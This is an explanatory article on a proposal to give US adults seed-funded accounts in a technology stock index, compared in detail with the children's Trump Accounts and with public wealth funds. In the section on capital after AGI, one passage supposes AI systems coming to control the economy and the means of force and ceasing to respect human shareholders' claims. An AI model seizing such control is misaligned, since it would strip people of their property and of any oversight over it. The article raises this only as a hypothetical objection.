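# Innovation Accounts: a proposal to give US adults shares in a technology stock fund

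## What the proposal says

Innovation Accounts are proposed investment accounts for adults in the United States. Each account would start with a deposit of $1,000 or $5,000 from a government or a donor. The money would buy shares in a broad set of technology companies, so the holder would gain if artificial intelligence (AI) made those companies more valuable. The investor and economist Sarah Cannon proposed them in the business magazine Fortune on 18 October 2026. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, modeled the accounts on Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children under 18. She argues that AI is enriching people who own shares, while people who own none still face its downsides, such as higher electricity prices and possibly lost jobs.

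The proposal is one person's commentary. Fortune (2026) attaches a standing notice to such pieces that the opinions are solely their authors'. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no bill to create Innovation Accounts, no sponsor in Congress and no published reply to the article.

A similar-sounding plan surfaced within days. On 20 October, Townhall's *Trump Accounts Could Be Coming to Millions More Americans* (2026), citing the New York Post, reported that the Trump administration was trying to open the children's accounts to everyone under 40. When a reporter asked about adults, President Trump said the administration was "looking at something as an alternative". A day later, *GOP senator unveils plan to expand Trump Accounts to people under 40* (Mion, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno planned legislation for the expansion. This idea is separate from Cannon's, and the difference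 that matters most to someone with no savings is the funding. Townhall's *Trump Accounts May Be Laying the Groundwork for Privatizing Social Security* (2026), which also draws on the Post, reported that the newly eligible adults would not get the government's $1,000, so they would have to find the money for their accounts.

Cannon has worked in both government and technology investing. Under President Obama, she was a policy adviser at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. According to *Sarah Cannon*, a 2020 profile in Fortune, she challenged the council's incoming director, Lawrence Summers, over his policy stance while she was an intern, which helped her win the full-time job. She then moved into venture capital, buying stakes in young companies, first at CapitalG, an investment arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, and then at Index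 Ventures. According to her speaker biography at Slush, a start-up conference, she next became general partner and head of Europe at the investment firm Coatue, where she led its private investments on the continent. She has since left Coatue. Most of her investing career was in companies not yet listed on a stock exchange, whereas Innovation Accounts would hold listed companies.

### Shares, dividends and index funds

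A share is a slice of ownership in a company. According to *Stocks*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, people buy shares because the price may rise, the company may pay out part of its earnings as a dividend, and the owner may get a vote in the company's affairs. Companies whose earnings are growing fast rarely pay dividends, and the SEC gives a technology start-up as an example. The large companies in a technology index are not start-ups, and some do pay dividends, but a holder of an Innovation Account should still expect most of any gain to come from a higher share price. That gain yields no cash until someone sells the shares, which is why the withdrawal rules matter so much to the design.

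Share prices also fall. Large-company shares as a group have lost money in about one year out of three, according to the SEC, though people who held them for about 15 years have generally done well. If a company fails, its shareholders are paid last and may get nothing.

To spread that risk, an investor can buy many companies at once. A stock index is a published list of companies with a rule for how much each one counts, and an index fund buys the companies on the list so that its return follows the index's. Under the most common rule, as the SEC explains in *Index Funds*, each company counts in proportion to its market capitalization, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. If an index held only two companies, one worth $3 trillion and the other $1 trillion, a $1,000 deposit would put $750 into the first and $250 into the second. Investors don't have to guess which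 company will win, but the fund can't leave out a company that looks overpriced, and the SEC counts this lack of flexibility among the risks of such funds. Index funds are often cheap to run, but whatever the manager charges comes out of the return.

Cannon gives the Nasdaq-100 as an example of a suitable index. Invesco, which sells a fund that follows the index, defines it in *Artificial intelligence isn't over-hyped, it may be under-hyped* as the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Although this definition does not mention technology, technology companies dominate the index because so many of the biggest ones chose to list on Nasdaq. Cannon would also accept "a similar tech-heavy index".

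The last concept is compound growth, which is growth on earlier growth. In *How does compound interest work?*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another federal agency, gives the example of a saver who deposits $1,000 at 5% a year. After one year the balance is $1,050. After two years it is $1,102.50, which includes $2.50 earned on the first year's $50 of interest. In general, a deposit P that grows at a yearly rate r becomes P × (1 + r)ⁿ after n years. After ten years at 5%, the $1,000 grows to about $1,629. If the saver had withdrawn the $50 of interest each year, the total would be $1,500, including the withdrawals.

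Shares do not grow at a steady rate, and losses compound too. A $1,000 account that falls 20% and then rises 20% ends at $960.

### How the accounts would work

Cannon gives two amounts for the seed money, or first deposit. She uses $1,000 to estimate the cost of an account for every adult, roughly $270 billion, and $5,000 to describe a trial run. Giving every adult a $5,000 account would cost five times as much as her estimate. She leaves open whether every adult would get an account, and also considers a limit on household wealth and rules that would favor workers in the industries that AI disrupts most.

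A private asset manager would invest the money under government oversight. Cannon prefers this to having the government hold stakes in AI companies, arguing that governments are poor at picking stocks. An index fund requires little stock picking, but someone must still choose the index, which would determine the companies the program buys. Cannon does not say whether the manager or the government would choose it, which agency would oversee the manager, or what the manager could charge.

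Holders could take out their gains at set intervals, "potentially every couple of years". This is the proposal's biggest difference from a retirement account, and the article does not work out how much growth holders would give up by withdrawing. Cannon calculates that $1,000 invested in the Nasdaq-100 a decade ago would have gained $5,727 by now, at 21% a year. That assumes no withdrawals. At the same rate, a holder who cashed out the gains every two years would draw about $464 each time, or about $2,320 over the decade, because the balance would drop back to $1,000 after each withdrawal. The money taken out might do more good outside the account than in it, but a reader of the article could easily suppose, wrongly, that holders would get both the regular withdrawals and the larger gain.

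Cannon wants the accounts to give people capital to retrain, start a business or cope with whatever comes next, though she concedes that the gains would not replace a lost job. A worker who lost a job two years after the accounts opened could draw that $464, or five times as much from the larger seed, only if the market had grown as fast as it did in the past decade. If the market had fallen over those two years, there would be no gains to draw.

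Federal or state governments could supply the seed money, but Cannon thinks philanthropy could do it faster and without adding to the federal deficit. She says AI has enriched founders, early employees, investors, and the foundations at laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of their wealth is in shares they have not been able to sell freely. She expects that to change soon and sees the proceeds as a source of money for the accounts.

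Gifts on this scale are plausible. Money Talks News' *Billionaires Are Gifting Stock to Children. Is It a Trick or Treat?* values Elon Musk's pledge of one SpaceX share to every American child at roughly $10.7 billion. It also reports that Anthropic is committing 5% of its shares, subject to shareholder approval, to a new public benefit fund that could give money directly to particular groups of people. In late November, Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions* reported that an Anthropic co-founder was about to make a large gift to the children's accounts. The donors Cannon has in mind are therefore already giving, though so far largely to children and often in shares of a single company.

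Her claim that philanthropy would be "deficit-neutral" is not quite right, because the Treasury may collect less tax even though it pays nothing out. A founder who donates shares that have risen in value can avoid the capital gains tax due on a sale, as Business Today points out about gifts to the children's accounts.

The most concrete part of the proposal is a pilot that could open 1 million accounts with $5,000 in each, reaching about one adult in 270. It would cost $5 billion plus administrative costs, and the government or philanthropists could expand it if it worked. Cannon does not say who would get the first accounts, how long the pilot would run or, more seriously, what would count as working. The balances would depend mostly on how technology shares performed, so the pilot could look like a success or a failure depending on whether it began before a boom or a crash, whatever the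 holders did with their money. To learn whether the accounts help people retrain or start businesses, someone would have to follow the holders alongside similar people who had no account.

The pilot is also in some tension with Cannon's call for government oversight of the manager. She says philanthropists could start it without waiting for Congress, but a privately funded program would come under the ordinary rules for funds and charities. Further oversight would probably require an agency with the legal authority to supervise the program, and perhaps a new law.

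### What Cannon leaves open

Cannon's short magazine commentary leaves some questions open, and the answers to several of them would affect how much an account is worth to its holder. Cannon expects debate over where the money comes from and how people use it.

Cannon calls Innovation Accounts an extension of Trump Accounts but does not say whether the same tax rules would apply. According to The Week's *Trump accounts*, holders of those accounts owe no tax on dividends or gains while the money stays in, but every withdrawal counts as taxable income, including the government's seed money, and a withdrawal before age 59½ may bring a penalty. That penalty is meant to keep retirement savings in place, so it would fit badly with Cannon's proposal, since she wants a 35-year-old who has lost a job to be able to use the money. Without special tax treatment, holders could owe tax on dividends each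 year and on gains whenever they sold, and many people with very small accounts would have investment income to report.

She also writes only about cashing out gains, and does not say whether the holder could ever withdraw the $1,000 seed. If not, the account would work like a small endowment, with the first $1,000 invested for life and only the gains available to the holder. An account that had fallen to $800 would pay nothing until it climbed back above $1,000. If the holder could withdraw the seed too, the account would be closer to a cash grant with a waiting period, and people short of money would have good reason to empty it as soon as they could.

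What happens to an account when its holder dies matters more here than it would for children's accounts, because "every American over 18" includes people in their eighties. The balance could pass to heirs, or it could return to the program and pay for someone else's account. For an older holder with no pressing need for cash, the right to leave the money to a child or grandchild might be most of the account's value. If the balance returned to the program, the holder would in effect have only the use of the gains for life, which fits poorly with an argument based on ownership.

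A fund normally casts the votes that come with its shares on behalf of its investors, as the SEC describes in *Enhancing Fund Voting Reporting*. Innovation Accounts would presumably follow the same practice if they used an ordinary index fund, so holders would have a financial stake in the technology companies but no direct say in how those companies behave. Cannon does not say whether the program's government overseers could tell the fund manager how to vote. If they could, the program would give officials some of the influence over companies that individual accounts might seem to avoid giving them.

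She also doesn't say whether the deposit would happen once or more than once. Her cost estimate covers a single deposit for everyone who is now an adult, but not for the several million more people who turn 18 each year. They would get nothing from a one-time program, while a standing program would need new money every year. She doesn't say whether holders, relatives or employers could add their own money either, as they can to a child's Trump Account, up to $5,000 a year. If they could, the people with money to spare would end up with the largest balances.

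## Trump Accounts, the program it copies

Congress created Trump Accounts in the One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The accounts opened for deposits on 4 July 2026. Each one is legally an individual retirement account (IRA), a tax-favored account that many Americans use to save for old age, with special rules while the owner is a child. The Treasury runs the program, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), its tax agency, writes the detailed rules.

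### Who gets an account and who can pay in

Any child with a Social Security number can have an account if it is opened before the year the child turns 18. Only US citizens born from 2025 through 2028 can receive the government's $1,000, once each. These conditions appear in the IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026), a proposed rule that also summarizes the law. A seven-year-old can therefore have an account but not the $1,000, and so can a baby who has a Social Security number but is not a citizen. Although the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Trump Accounts: Overview and Policy Considerations* (2026) that the account itself requires citizenship, the IRS requires only a Social Security number.

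Relatives, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year to a child's account, a limit that will rise with inflation after 2027. Within that $5,000, an employer can contribute up to $2,500 a year per employee, and the employee owes no income tax on the money when it is contributed.

News reports sometimes confuse the two limits. For example, an Associated Press guide for parents (Morga and Grantham-Philips, 2026) gave $2,500 of pretax income as the most that parents can contribute. Under IRS rules, parents can contribute the full $5,000 if nobody else contributes, but they get no tax deduction for it. If parents put in $3,000 and a grandparent adds another $3,000, the $1,000 excess incurs a 6% penalty, or $60, every year until someone removes it.

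The government's $1,000 does not count toward the $5,000, and neither do gifts that charities and state or local governments make through the Treasury. These donors must give the same amount to every child in a class, which can be all children in the country, those in a certain area or those born in certain years. Donors can't select poor families directly, but they can choose poor areas, as Michael and Susan Dell did with their $250 gifts.

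### When the holder can use the money

Nobody can withdraw money before 1 January of the year the child turns 18. The one exception is that a family can move the whole balance into an ABLE account, a savings account for disabled people, in the year the child turns 17.

After that, the ordinary IRA rules apply. Holders can spend the money on anything, but those younger than 59½ pay income tax on the withdrawal and usually an additional 10%. Some uses are exempt from the additional 10%, and the lists of permitted uses in some news reports seem to come from these exemptions. According to the Congressional Research Service, they include higher education, up to $10,000 toward a first home, up to $5,000 after a birth or adoption, up to $1,000 a year for personal emergencies, and health insurance premiums during unemployment. Losing a job is not enough by itself to qualify for an exemption, and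 starting a business is not on the list.

On withdrawal, the holder owes income tax on the government's deposit, on contributions from employers and charities, and on all the growth. Money that relatives paid in comes out tax-free because it was already taxed. For example, if a parent's $2,000 and the government's $1,000 together grow to $10,000, a holder who withdraws the whole balance owes tax on $8,000.

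### The investment rule

Until the year the child turns 18, section 530A of the tax code allows the account to hold only certain mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Each fund must track a "qualified index", use no leverage (borrowing or similar techniques that magnify gains and losses), and charge no more than 0.1% a year in fees and expenses. The Treasury can add further criteria.

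A qualified index is either the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, or another index that meets three conditions:

- It consists of shares in "primarily" US companies.
- Regulated futures contracts on it trade on a qualified exchange. A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date.
- It is not an "industry or sector-specific index", although it may select companies by market capitalization.

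The law therefore bars funds that track sector-specific indexes, such as an index of technology companies. The Nasdaq-100, Cannon's example, is a harder case because its rules don't favor technology companies. It appears to meet the first two conditions. Futures on it trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and the IRS would treat any index with at least 90% of its weight in US companies as primarily American. The IRS lists the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, as an index that meets this second condition.

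On a literal reading, the Nasdaq-100 would fail the third condition. Under the proposed rule, an index is sector-specific if a company's inclusion "depends on the business or industry in which the issuing company is engaged". The rule applies this to any index that uses industry classification codes to decide which companies to include. The Nasdaq-100 leaves out financial companies, which Nasdaq identifies using an industry classification, so a large bank listed on Nasdaq can't join the index because of the business it is in.

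It is also reasonable to argue that the Nasdaq-100 is not sector-specific. The term ordinarily means an index confined to a sector, and the Nasdaq-100 excludes one sector and admits all the others. The IRS does not mention the index, and its rule is still a proposal. The public could comment until 20 October 2026, and the agency intends to publish final rules by early January 2027. Unless the wording changes, a cautious account provider would probably avoid the index.

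The program itself invests more conventionally, in funds that track broad US indexes. All contributions at launch went into the State Street SPDR Portfolio S&P 500 ETF, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Investment Lineup for Trump Accounts*. The Treasury also picked four alternatives for parents to choose from later. One follows the S&P 500, and the other three follow broader US indexes. The default fund charges 0.02% a year, or 20 cents on a $1,000 balance, and the alternatives charge 0.03%, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Treasury Announces Trump Account Investment Options*.

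### Nearly 70 million accounts, 1.7 million deposits

At first, an adult had to sign a child up for an account. About 8 million children had accounts this way by the autumn, according to Morga and Grantham-Philips, although counts vary. UA.News' *US Treasury enrolls over 60 million children in Trump Accounts*, citing Fortune, reported that the Treasury had processed 5.6 million applications, while an estimated 73.4 million children were eligible.

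The Treasury then opened accounts for the remaining children. In April the Congressional Research Service had reported that the department did not plan to do this, because it feared breaking privacy laws. A temporary regulation published on 30 September allowed automatic enrollment, which added more than 60 million children from 1 October and brought the total to nearly 70 million.

A parent or guardian must claim an automatically created account by verifying their identity and their relationship to the child, according to *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026). Until they do, nobody can manage the account and relatives can't pay into it. Brad Gerstner, an investor who helped develop the program, estimated that roughly 90% of accounts were still unclaimed in late November (ConsumerAffairs, *Millions of Trump Accounts for kids are still unclaimed*). That share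 has probably fallen since, because a Treasury official reported millions of new claims around Thanksgiving.

To get the $1,000, an adult who expects to claim the child as a dependent must also choose the deposit on IRS Form 4547. The law does not let the Treasury make that choice for them. By early December, 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000, according to *Millions of Parents Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts*, a Wall Street Journal article (Pinsker, 2026).

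Automatic enrollment seems to have done little so far to increase the number of children receiving the federal deposit. The government had paid out $1.3 billion in seed money by 7 October, or 1.3 million deposits, only about 400,000 more than two months earlier. The number of children receiving the Dells' gifts, which need no action from a parent, rose from 1.2 million shortly before automatic enrollment to nearly 25 million afterward. The two groups of children differ in age and family income, but a gap that large is hard to explain by anything except the paperwork. Jin Huang, who co-directs the Center for Social Development at Washington University in St. Louis, told the Associated Press that each extra step lowers participation and that the barriers are particularly high for low-income families.

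### How much money is in the accounts

The most recent total with a breakdown is from 7 October, when the White House said the accounts had received more than $4.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nearly 70 Million Children Now Have A Trump Account* (2026). Philanthropists had given $2.6 billion, the government $1.3 billion, and family and friends more than $600 million. The total averages about $64 per account, but most accounts were empty. Victoria's *Nearly 70 Million Children Now Have Trump Accounts* reported that, later that month, the IRS said 27 million accounts had received money.

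*Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026), which the White House published on 1 December, repeats a total the program had first announced a week earlier. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026), the $9 billion combines seed payments with commitments from families and philanthropists, and the program did not say how much of the committed money had reached the accounts. Comparing it with October's $4.5 billion therefore can't show how fast deposits are growing. Contributions from family and friends passed $1 billion in November, with more than 3 million people contributing.

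The Treasury and the IRS expect the rules on the $1,000 deposit to affect 15 million children, according to California Insider's *Treasury to Deposit $1,000 Into Each Eligible Trump Account*. Paying all of them would cost the government $15 billion. When the law passed, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a nonprofit that argues for lower deficits, projected a cost of $17 billion by 2028, as *Social Security admin to fast track Trump Account enrollment for eligible kids* (2026) reported. The government has made only about $1.7 billion in seed payments so far, partly because many of the children who will qualify are not born yet and about three-quarters of those who already qualify have not received the money. The government also gives up some tax revenue because employers' contributions and investment growth aren't taxed until withdrawal.

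### Who gains most

Critics say the accounts will widen the wealth gap because richer families can afford to pay in more, and the arithmetic supports them. At 7% a year, the $1,000 deposit grows to about $3,380 over 18 years. (Scripps News' *'Trump accounts' will bring financial literacy for millions, Treasury Secretary says* gives $3,570, which is a little too high for that rate.) If a family also adds $5,000 at the end of each year, the account reaches about $173,000, roughly 50 times as much.

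The tax rules also favor richer families. The Congressional Research Service points out that deferring tax is worth more to people who pay higher rates, and well-paid parents may be more likely to work for an employer that contributes. In 2025, 83% of the highest-earning tenth of workers had access to a retirement plan at work, compared with 36% of the lowest-earning tenth. The $1,000 federal deposit by itself narrows the wealth gap in percentage terms, because it is a much larger addition to a poor child's wealth than to a rich child's. But it can do that only for children who receive it, and early signs suggest that few poorer families are signing up. In July, Commonwealth, a nonprofit that works on financial security, surveyed parents who had an eligible child and a household income under $80,000. Of these, 62% had heard of the accounts, and only a tenth of those who had heard of them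 said they had signed up, or about 6% of all the parents surveyed.

Some parents may worry that an account could make their family ineligible for benefits. Several programs for people on low incomes, including food assistance and Medicaid, limit the assets that at least some applicants can have. The law does not settle how those programs should treat the accounts, and as of April federal agencies had generally not said.

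The available figures on family income do not settle the matter. When the accounts launched, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that 86% of the first 6 million children signed up came from families earning less than $200,000. In October, the White House put the share at 80% of all accounts. Almost every child had an account by then, so the second figure mostly describes American families in general. Comparing the two figures suggests that families earning above $200,000 were not overrepresented among the early sign-ups. But both figures group families earning $30,000 with those earning $190,000, and the criticism is mainly about the lower-income families.

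Bessent also argues that the program should be judged by how many households come to own shares. He told Scripps News that he wanted to cut the proportion of households with no stake in the market from 38% toward zero. The accounts could achieve that and still leave wealth more unequal if most children end up with a few thousand dollars and some with six figures. Other critics object that the money arrives too late to help families during a child's early years, when poverty is most likely, and that it does not make up for recent cuts to food assistance and Medicaid.

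Lawmakers have introduced eight bills to amend the Trump Accounts program, according to *How Trump Accounts Could Change Next* (Farrington, 2026). The proposals with the most momentum would make the $1,000 deposit permanent, write automatic enrollment into the law, and index contributions to inflation. Others would allow cryptocurrency funds or transfers to health savings accounts.

### How Innovation Accounts would differ

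Cannon borrows the seed deposit and the index fund from Trump Accounts, but changes most of the rules around them.

| | Trump Accounts | Innovation Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 18 when the account opens; $1,000 only for citizens born 2025–2028 | 18 and over |
| Index | S&P 500 by default; sector-specific indexes barred | Nasdaq-100 or a similar technology-heavy index |
| Access | None until the year the holder turns 18, then IRA rules | Gains at set intervals, perhaps every couple of years |
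| Tax | Deferred until withdrawal, then income tax and often an extra 10% before age 59½ | Not specified |
| Funding | $1,000 from the federal government, plus family, employers and donors | $1,000 or $5,000 from a government or donors |

The difference in access would affect returns even if both accounts held the same fund. At a steady 7%, a baby's untouched $1,000 grows to about $3,380 in 18 years. An adult who starts with the same $1,000 and withdraws the gains every two years collects about $145 each time. After 18 years, that adult has withdrawn about $1,300 and still has the original $1,000, for a total of about $2,300. That is nearly $1,100 less than the baby has, though getting some of the money early may well be better for someone who needs it.

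Copying the tax rules could do more harm than good. Deferring tax is valuable over decades but worth little over two years, and IRA withdrawals are taxed as ordinary income, often at a higher rate than long-term gains in a normal investment account. Many single people with modest earnings pay no federal tax on such gains, but under IRA rules they could owe income tax on the same money, plus the penalty for early withdrawal.

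The Trump Accounts rules on large gifts would not suit her plan either. They let donors choose recipients only by place and year of birth, so they would not allow the wealth limit or the priority for disrupted workers that she is considering. Either condition would also require someone to check each applicant's assets or work history before paying in the seed money.

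## The case for giving adults their own shares

Cannon cites an April 2026 Gallup poll that found 58% of US adults own stock, much of it in retirement accounts. Her cost estimate implies there are about 270 million adults, which would mean roughly 113 million own none.

Counting owners makes the gains look more widely spread than they are, because someone with $500 in a retirement plan counts the same as someone with $5 million. Outside workplace retirement plans, the richest tenth of households held about 87% of corporate shares and mutual funds in 2025, and the poorer half held about 1%, according to Federal Reserve data. When the Nasdaq-100 rose about 20% in the first half of 2026, a household with $500,000 in a fund that follows it gained about $100,000, and one with $2,000 gained about $400.

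### If AI moves income from workers to owners

One argument for giving adults shares is that AI will raise the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. A company that can buy software to do a job has less need to pay a person, and the money goes to whoever owns the software, the chips and the data centers. Most people live on wages and own little, so the argument concludes that they will get a smaller part of what the economy produces unless they come to own some capital.

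Workers' share of national income can fall without their pay falling. Suppose workers now receive 60% of national income and owners 40%, and AI makes the split even. If the economy stayed the same size, a worker on $60,000 whose pay followed the average would drop to $50,000. If AI also made the economy 20% larger, that worker would still earn $60,000, while owners' total income would rise by half.

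Replacing lost wages would take much larger sums than anything Cannon proposes. At a 5% return, someone would need $200,000 of capital to replace $10,000 a year in wages. A $5,000 account would produce $250 a year.

Supporters of the accounts count on growth over time. "Welfare checks do not compound, but ownership compounds," Brad Gerstner, the investor behind Trump Accounts, told the New York Post, as Townhall reported. He is right about shares that people leave alone, but that growth comes from reinvesting the returns, which a fund held in common can also do. A holder who cashes out the gains every two years, as Cannon would allow, gives up most of that growth.

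Cannon presents her plan as part of a broader idea, universal basic capital, under which everyone would own income-producing assets whether or not AI had affected their work. She names three supporters: OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Senator Bernie Sanders and Massachusetts Institute of Technology economist David Autor. Autor is known for research on how automation and trade with China changed American jobs, and he has been fairly hopeful about AI and work. His 2024 essay in Noema magazine, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class*, argued that AI could help people without elite training do more expert work.

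Someone can hold that view and still want universal basic capital as a precaution. It would give people some extra wealth if wages hold up and a second source of income if wages fall. Its supporters can also disagree about whether people should own the assets individually or together.

### Shares as insurance

Cannon's complaint that people without shares are harmed by AI but get none of its gains is close to an argument for insurance. If an advance in AI eliminates a translator's job and also raises technology companies' profits, their shares should go up just when she needs money. She therefore has more reason to own them than someone whose income already rises with AI.

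This argument does not depend on a confident forecast about jobs. If AI disappoints, the shares may fall, but the translator keeps her work. Her weak return is like a fire insurance premium on a house that never burned. She has also lost none of her own savings, because someone else paid for the initial deposit.

Jobs and share prices often fall together in a recession. If AI investment collapsed, a software engineer could lose their job while their shares lost value. So the insurance works only if technology shares rise when AI displaces workers, which is far from certain.

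Even if they do, the payout would be small. In the earlier example, the economy does not grow, and splitting it evenly between workers and owners would raise owners' income by a quarter. If the account also rose by a quarter, a $5,000 balance would gain $1,250, while the worker would lose $10,000 a year in wages. The gain would cover about six and a half weeks of the first year's loss.

Ordinary insurance makes larger payouts from the same money because it pays only people who suffer a loss. A universal account would pay a nurse with a secure job as much as a translator with no clients. But nobody would have to prove that AI caused a layoff, which could be very hard when an employer stops hiring or a freelancer's orders dwindle over a year or two. Holders who fear losing their jobs could also use the money to retrain beforehand.

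### Property and benefits

If a future government might be less generous than today's, people are safer owning shares in their own name than relying on a promise of later help. Congress can cut a benefit with an ordinary vote. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a law that had ended Social Security payments to a deported man, and ruled that workers do not acquire a property right in their future benefits by paying into the system. Shares, however, would be private property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation if it takes them.

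AI could make that worry more pressing. Governments look after their citizens partly out of goodwill, but also because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers can strike, and an educated population makes a country richer and stronger. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this leverage, and a benefit that depended only on goodwill would be less secure. On this reasoning, people should acquire property while governments still need them.

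Widespread ownership may also protect the accounts from government interference, because interfering would anger everyone who has one. Gerstner hopes for a deeper political effect. He said the children's program "makes every child in America a capitalist from birth", according to WIBC's *Sen. Young Hosts Brad Gerstner at SOTU to Launch "Trump Accounts"* (2026). CBS News' *We Ask the Inventor of Trump Accounts* describes his plan to give every child a stake in the market as "a play to save capitalism".

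Adults can vote, so accounts for them could have political effects sooner. Some of those effects might be unwelcome, because holders would have a reason to oppose taxes or safety rules that lowered technology share prices. That reason would be weak for most holders, since a 10% fall would cost the owner of a $1,000 account only $100.

The legal protection of an account in the holder's name makes it harder for a government to go back on its word, but not impossible. A government can raise the tax on gains, delay withdrawals or change what the account may hold without taking the account away. Argentina went much further in 2008, when it nationalized its private pension system and moved workers' individual accounts into the state system.

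There is also a risk that accounts replace benefits. The Townhall article that quotes Gerstner supports expanding the accounts to adults as a possible first step away from Social Security and toward retirement savings that people own, although it adds that the administration has not explicitly endorsed this aim. Social Security pays retired workers a monthly amount for life, whatever the stock market does, and replaces a larger share of earnings for low earners than for high earners. Anyone who gave up part of it for an account would have a stronger legal claim to the money but less certainty about the amount, which could easily be a bad trade for a low earner.

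### Capital after AGI

All of this becomes more extreme if companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and robots take over physical work. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can fully replace human labor, the share of income going to the machines' owners will rise toward 100%.

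People who start with nothing could then no longer build wealth by saving, because nobody would pay them much to work. Owners who earned the same return and reinvested all of it would each keep the same fraction of total wealth, and those who spent their returns would fall behind. Someone's position decades later would depend heavily on what they, or their parents, had owned before AGI. Money might also buy more than it does now. A rich investor today can fail because too few talented people want the job, whereas anyone with enough computers could run as many copies of a talented AI as they liked.

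If that is right, even a small stake bought now could matter a great deal. Giving every American adult $1,000 in shares would cost $270 billion, about 0.05% of the world's roughly $500 trillion in wealth. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the shares kept pace, each $1,000 would become $1 million. The holders could live well and still have almost no influence compared with the largest owners.

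They would also have to leave the money invested. Cannon's regular withdrawals make sense for a worker who needs help between jobs, but they would reduce the holdings of anyone trying to keep a share of an economy run by machines.

One reply is that savings would hardly matter in a world that rich. A very small tax could give everyone a comfortable life, and private wealth would matter mainly to people who wanted more, such as political influence or enormous sums to give away. This reply assumes that whoever held power would choose to collect the tax and share it. Trammell and Patel propose large taxes on inheritance and wealth, so someone could accept their account of the problem without supporting individual accounts as the solution.

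A more basic objection is that property claims may stop being enforced. A share has value because courts enforce the owner's rights and officials obey the courts. If AI systems came to control both the economy and the means of force, it is hard to see what would make them respect a list of human shareholders. People could also lose their claims in less dramatic ways, as they often have in revolutions and wars. Shares are probably safer than cash, since they are claims on companies that own useful things, but they still depend on enforcement.

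Small shareholders rely on the same property law as billionaires, who have strong reasons to defend it. People who live on government benefits may have no such powerful allies. But having billionaires as allies helps small shareholders only while human owners, rich or not, have some power to defend that law.

The accounts would therefore matter most if AI cut wages sharply, courts still protected ownership, and governments did little else to share the gains. Nobody can put a reliable probability on that combination, but it seems plausible. That possibility is a reason to want some capital before AGI arrives, but a much weaker reason for someone behind on the rent to prefer $1,000 in shares to $1,000 in cash.

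### The plans for adults in Washington

President Trump talked about accounts for adults months before Cannon's article. On 6 July, two days after the children's accounts opened for deposits, Datoc (2026) reported in *White House floats Trump Accounts for 'grown-ups'* that Trump was looking at a similar program for adults. That month, Trump said he wanted to talk to Congress about a plan like Australia's, and that it would be "more for grown-ups as opposed to children", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Government-Seeded Accounts Could Test Trump’s ‘Communists’ Claim*.

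He was presumably referring to superannuation, the Australian system in which employers must pay 12% of a worker's earnings into a retirement account. A worker earning $50,000 would get $6,000 a year, which is more than Cannon's larger seed and arrives every year. However, contributions stop when wages stop, so the system gives little new help to someone who has already lost a job to AI.

Gerstner's simpler idea, which the New York Post reported on 20 October, was to open Trump Accounts to everyone under 40. This would make roughly another 100 million people eligible, and new legislation could come "within months", according to the Post's report as relayed by Townhall (2026). Gerstner's version doesn't include the $1,000 that children get. Giving that amount to each newly eligible person would cost about $100 billion.

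Without that deposit, the gain for many adults would be modest. Anyone with earnings can already open an IRA and buy an index fund in it. Depending on how Congress wrote the law, the main change might be that employers and charities could also contribute, and that people without earnings could have an account. Gerstner told the Post that the accounts put a million dollars within everyone's grasp. At a 7% annual return, a 25-year-old would need to add $5,000 every year until 65 to reach that amount, and it would buy much less by then because of inflation. A single $1,000 deposit would grow to about $15,000 over the same 40 years.

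When a reporter asked Trump about Gerstner's plan that day, he said "we haven't thought of it", and that the administration was looking at "something different" because adults were a different matter. He gave no details of the alternative.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, immediately took up the under-40 idea. He said he would lead the effort in the Senate and that the change would help people "buy homes, wipe out student debt, and invest in their own futures", according to a Yahoo Finance report that alchristie reposted in *Expansion of Trump Accounts!* The present rules exempt withdrawals for a first home from the extra 10% tax, but generally not withdrawals to repay student loans, so Moreno would need to change the withdrawal rules as well as the age limit.

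The plans seem to have made little progress since the midterm elections in November. As of early December, no text of a Moreno bill appears to be public. Accounts for adults are also not among the three ideas that Farrington found had the most momentum. This Congress ends in early January, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

Trump's attention may also have moved elsewhere. Before the elections, he promised American adults $5,000 checks if Republicans kept both houses of Congress. That offer seems to have lapsed. On 20 November, *Here's what Trump thinks he could work on with Democrats* (Datoc, 2026) reported that Trump thought he could work with newly elected Democrats on health care, immigration, college sports and tax credits for films.

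In late November, Gerstner was still saying he wanted "everybody to own shares of Nvidia, in Anthropic, in OpenAI", and he promised "huge announcements", Business Today reported. He pointed to the 70 million existing accounts, all of them for children, as the way to do it.

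## The case for a public fund that pays dividends

Instead of giving people shares, a government could keep the shares in a public wealth fund and pay everyone from the returns. In such a fund, the government owns a large pool of income-producing assets and spends the return on social welfare. Matt Bruenig set out a detailed American version in a 2018 paper for People's Policy Project, the think tank he founded. Individuals have no balance of their own, so they can't cash out in a crash or leave a balance to their children.

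Pooling the shares does not give each adult more money. If the $270 billion needed for Cannon's $1,000 accounts went into a common fund that paid out 5% a year, each adult would get $50 a year. The largest proposal for a fund of AI shares promises much more because the government would take the shares from the companies instead of buying them.

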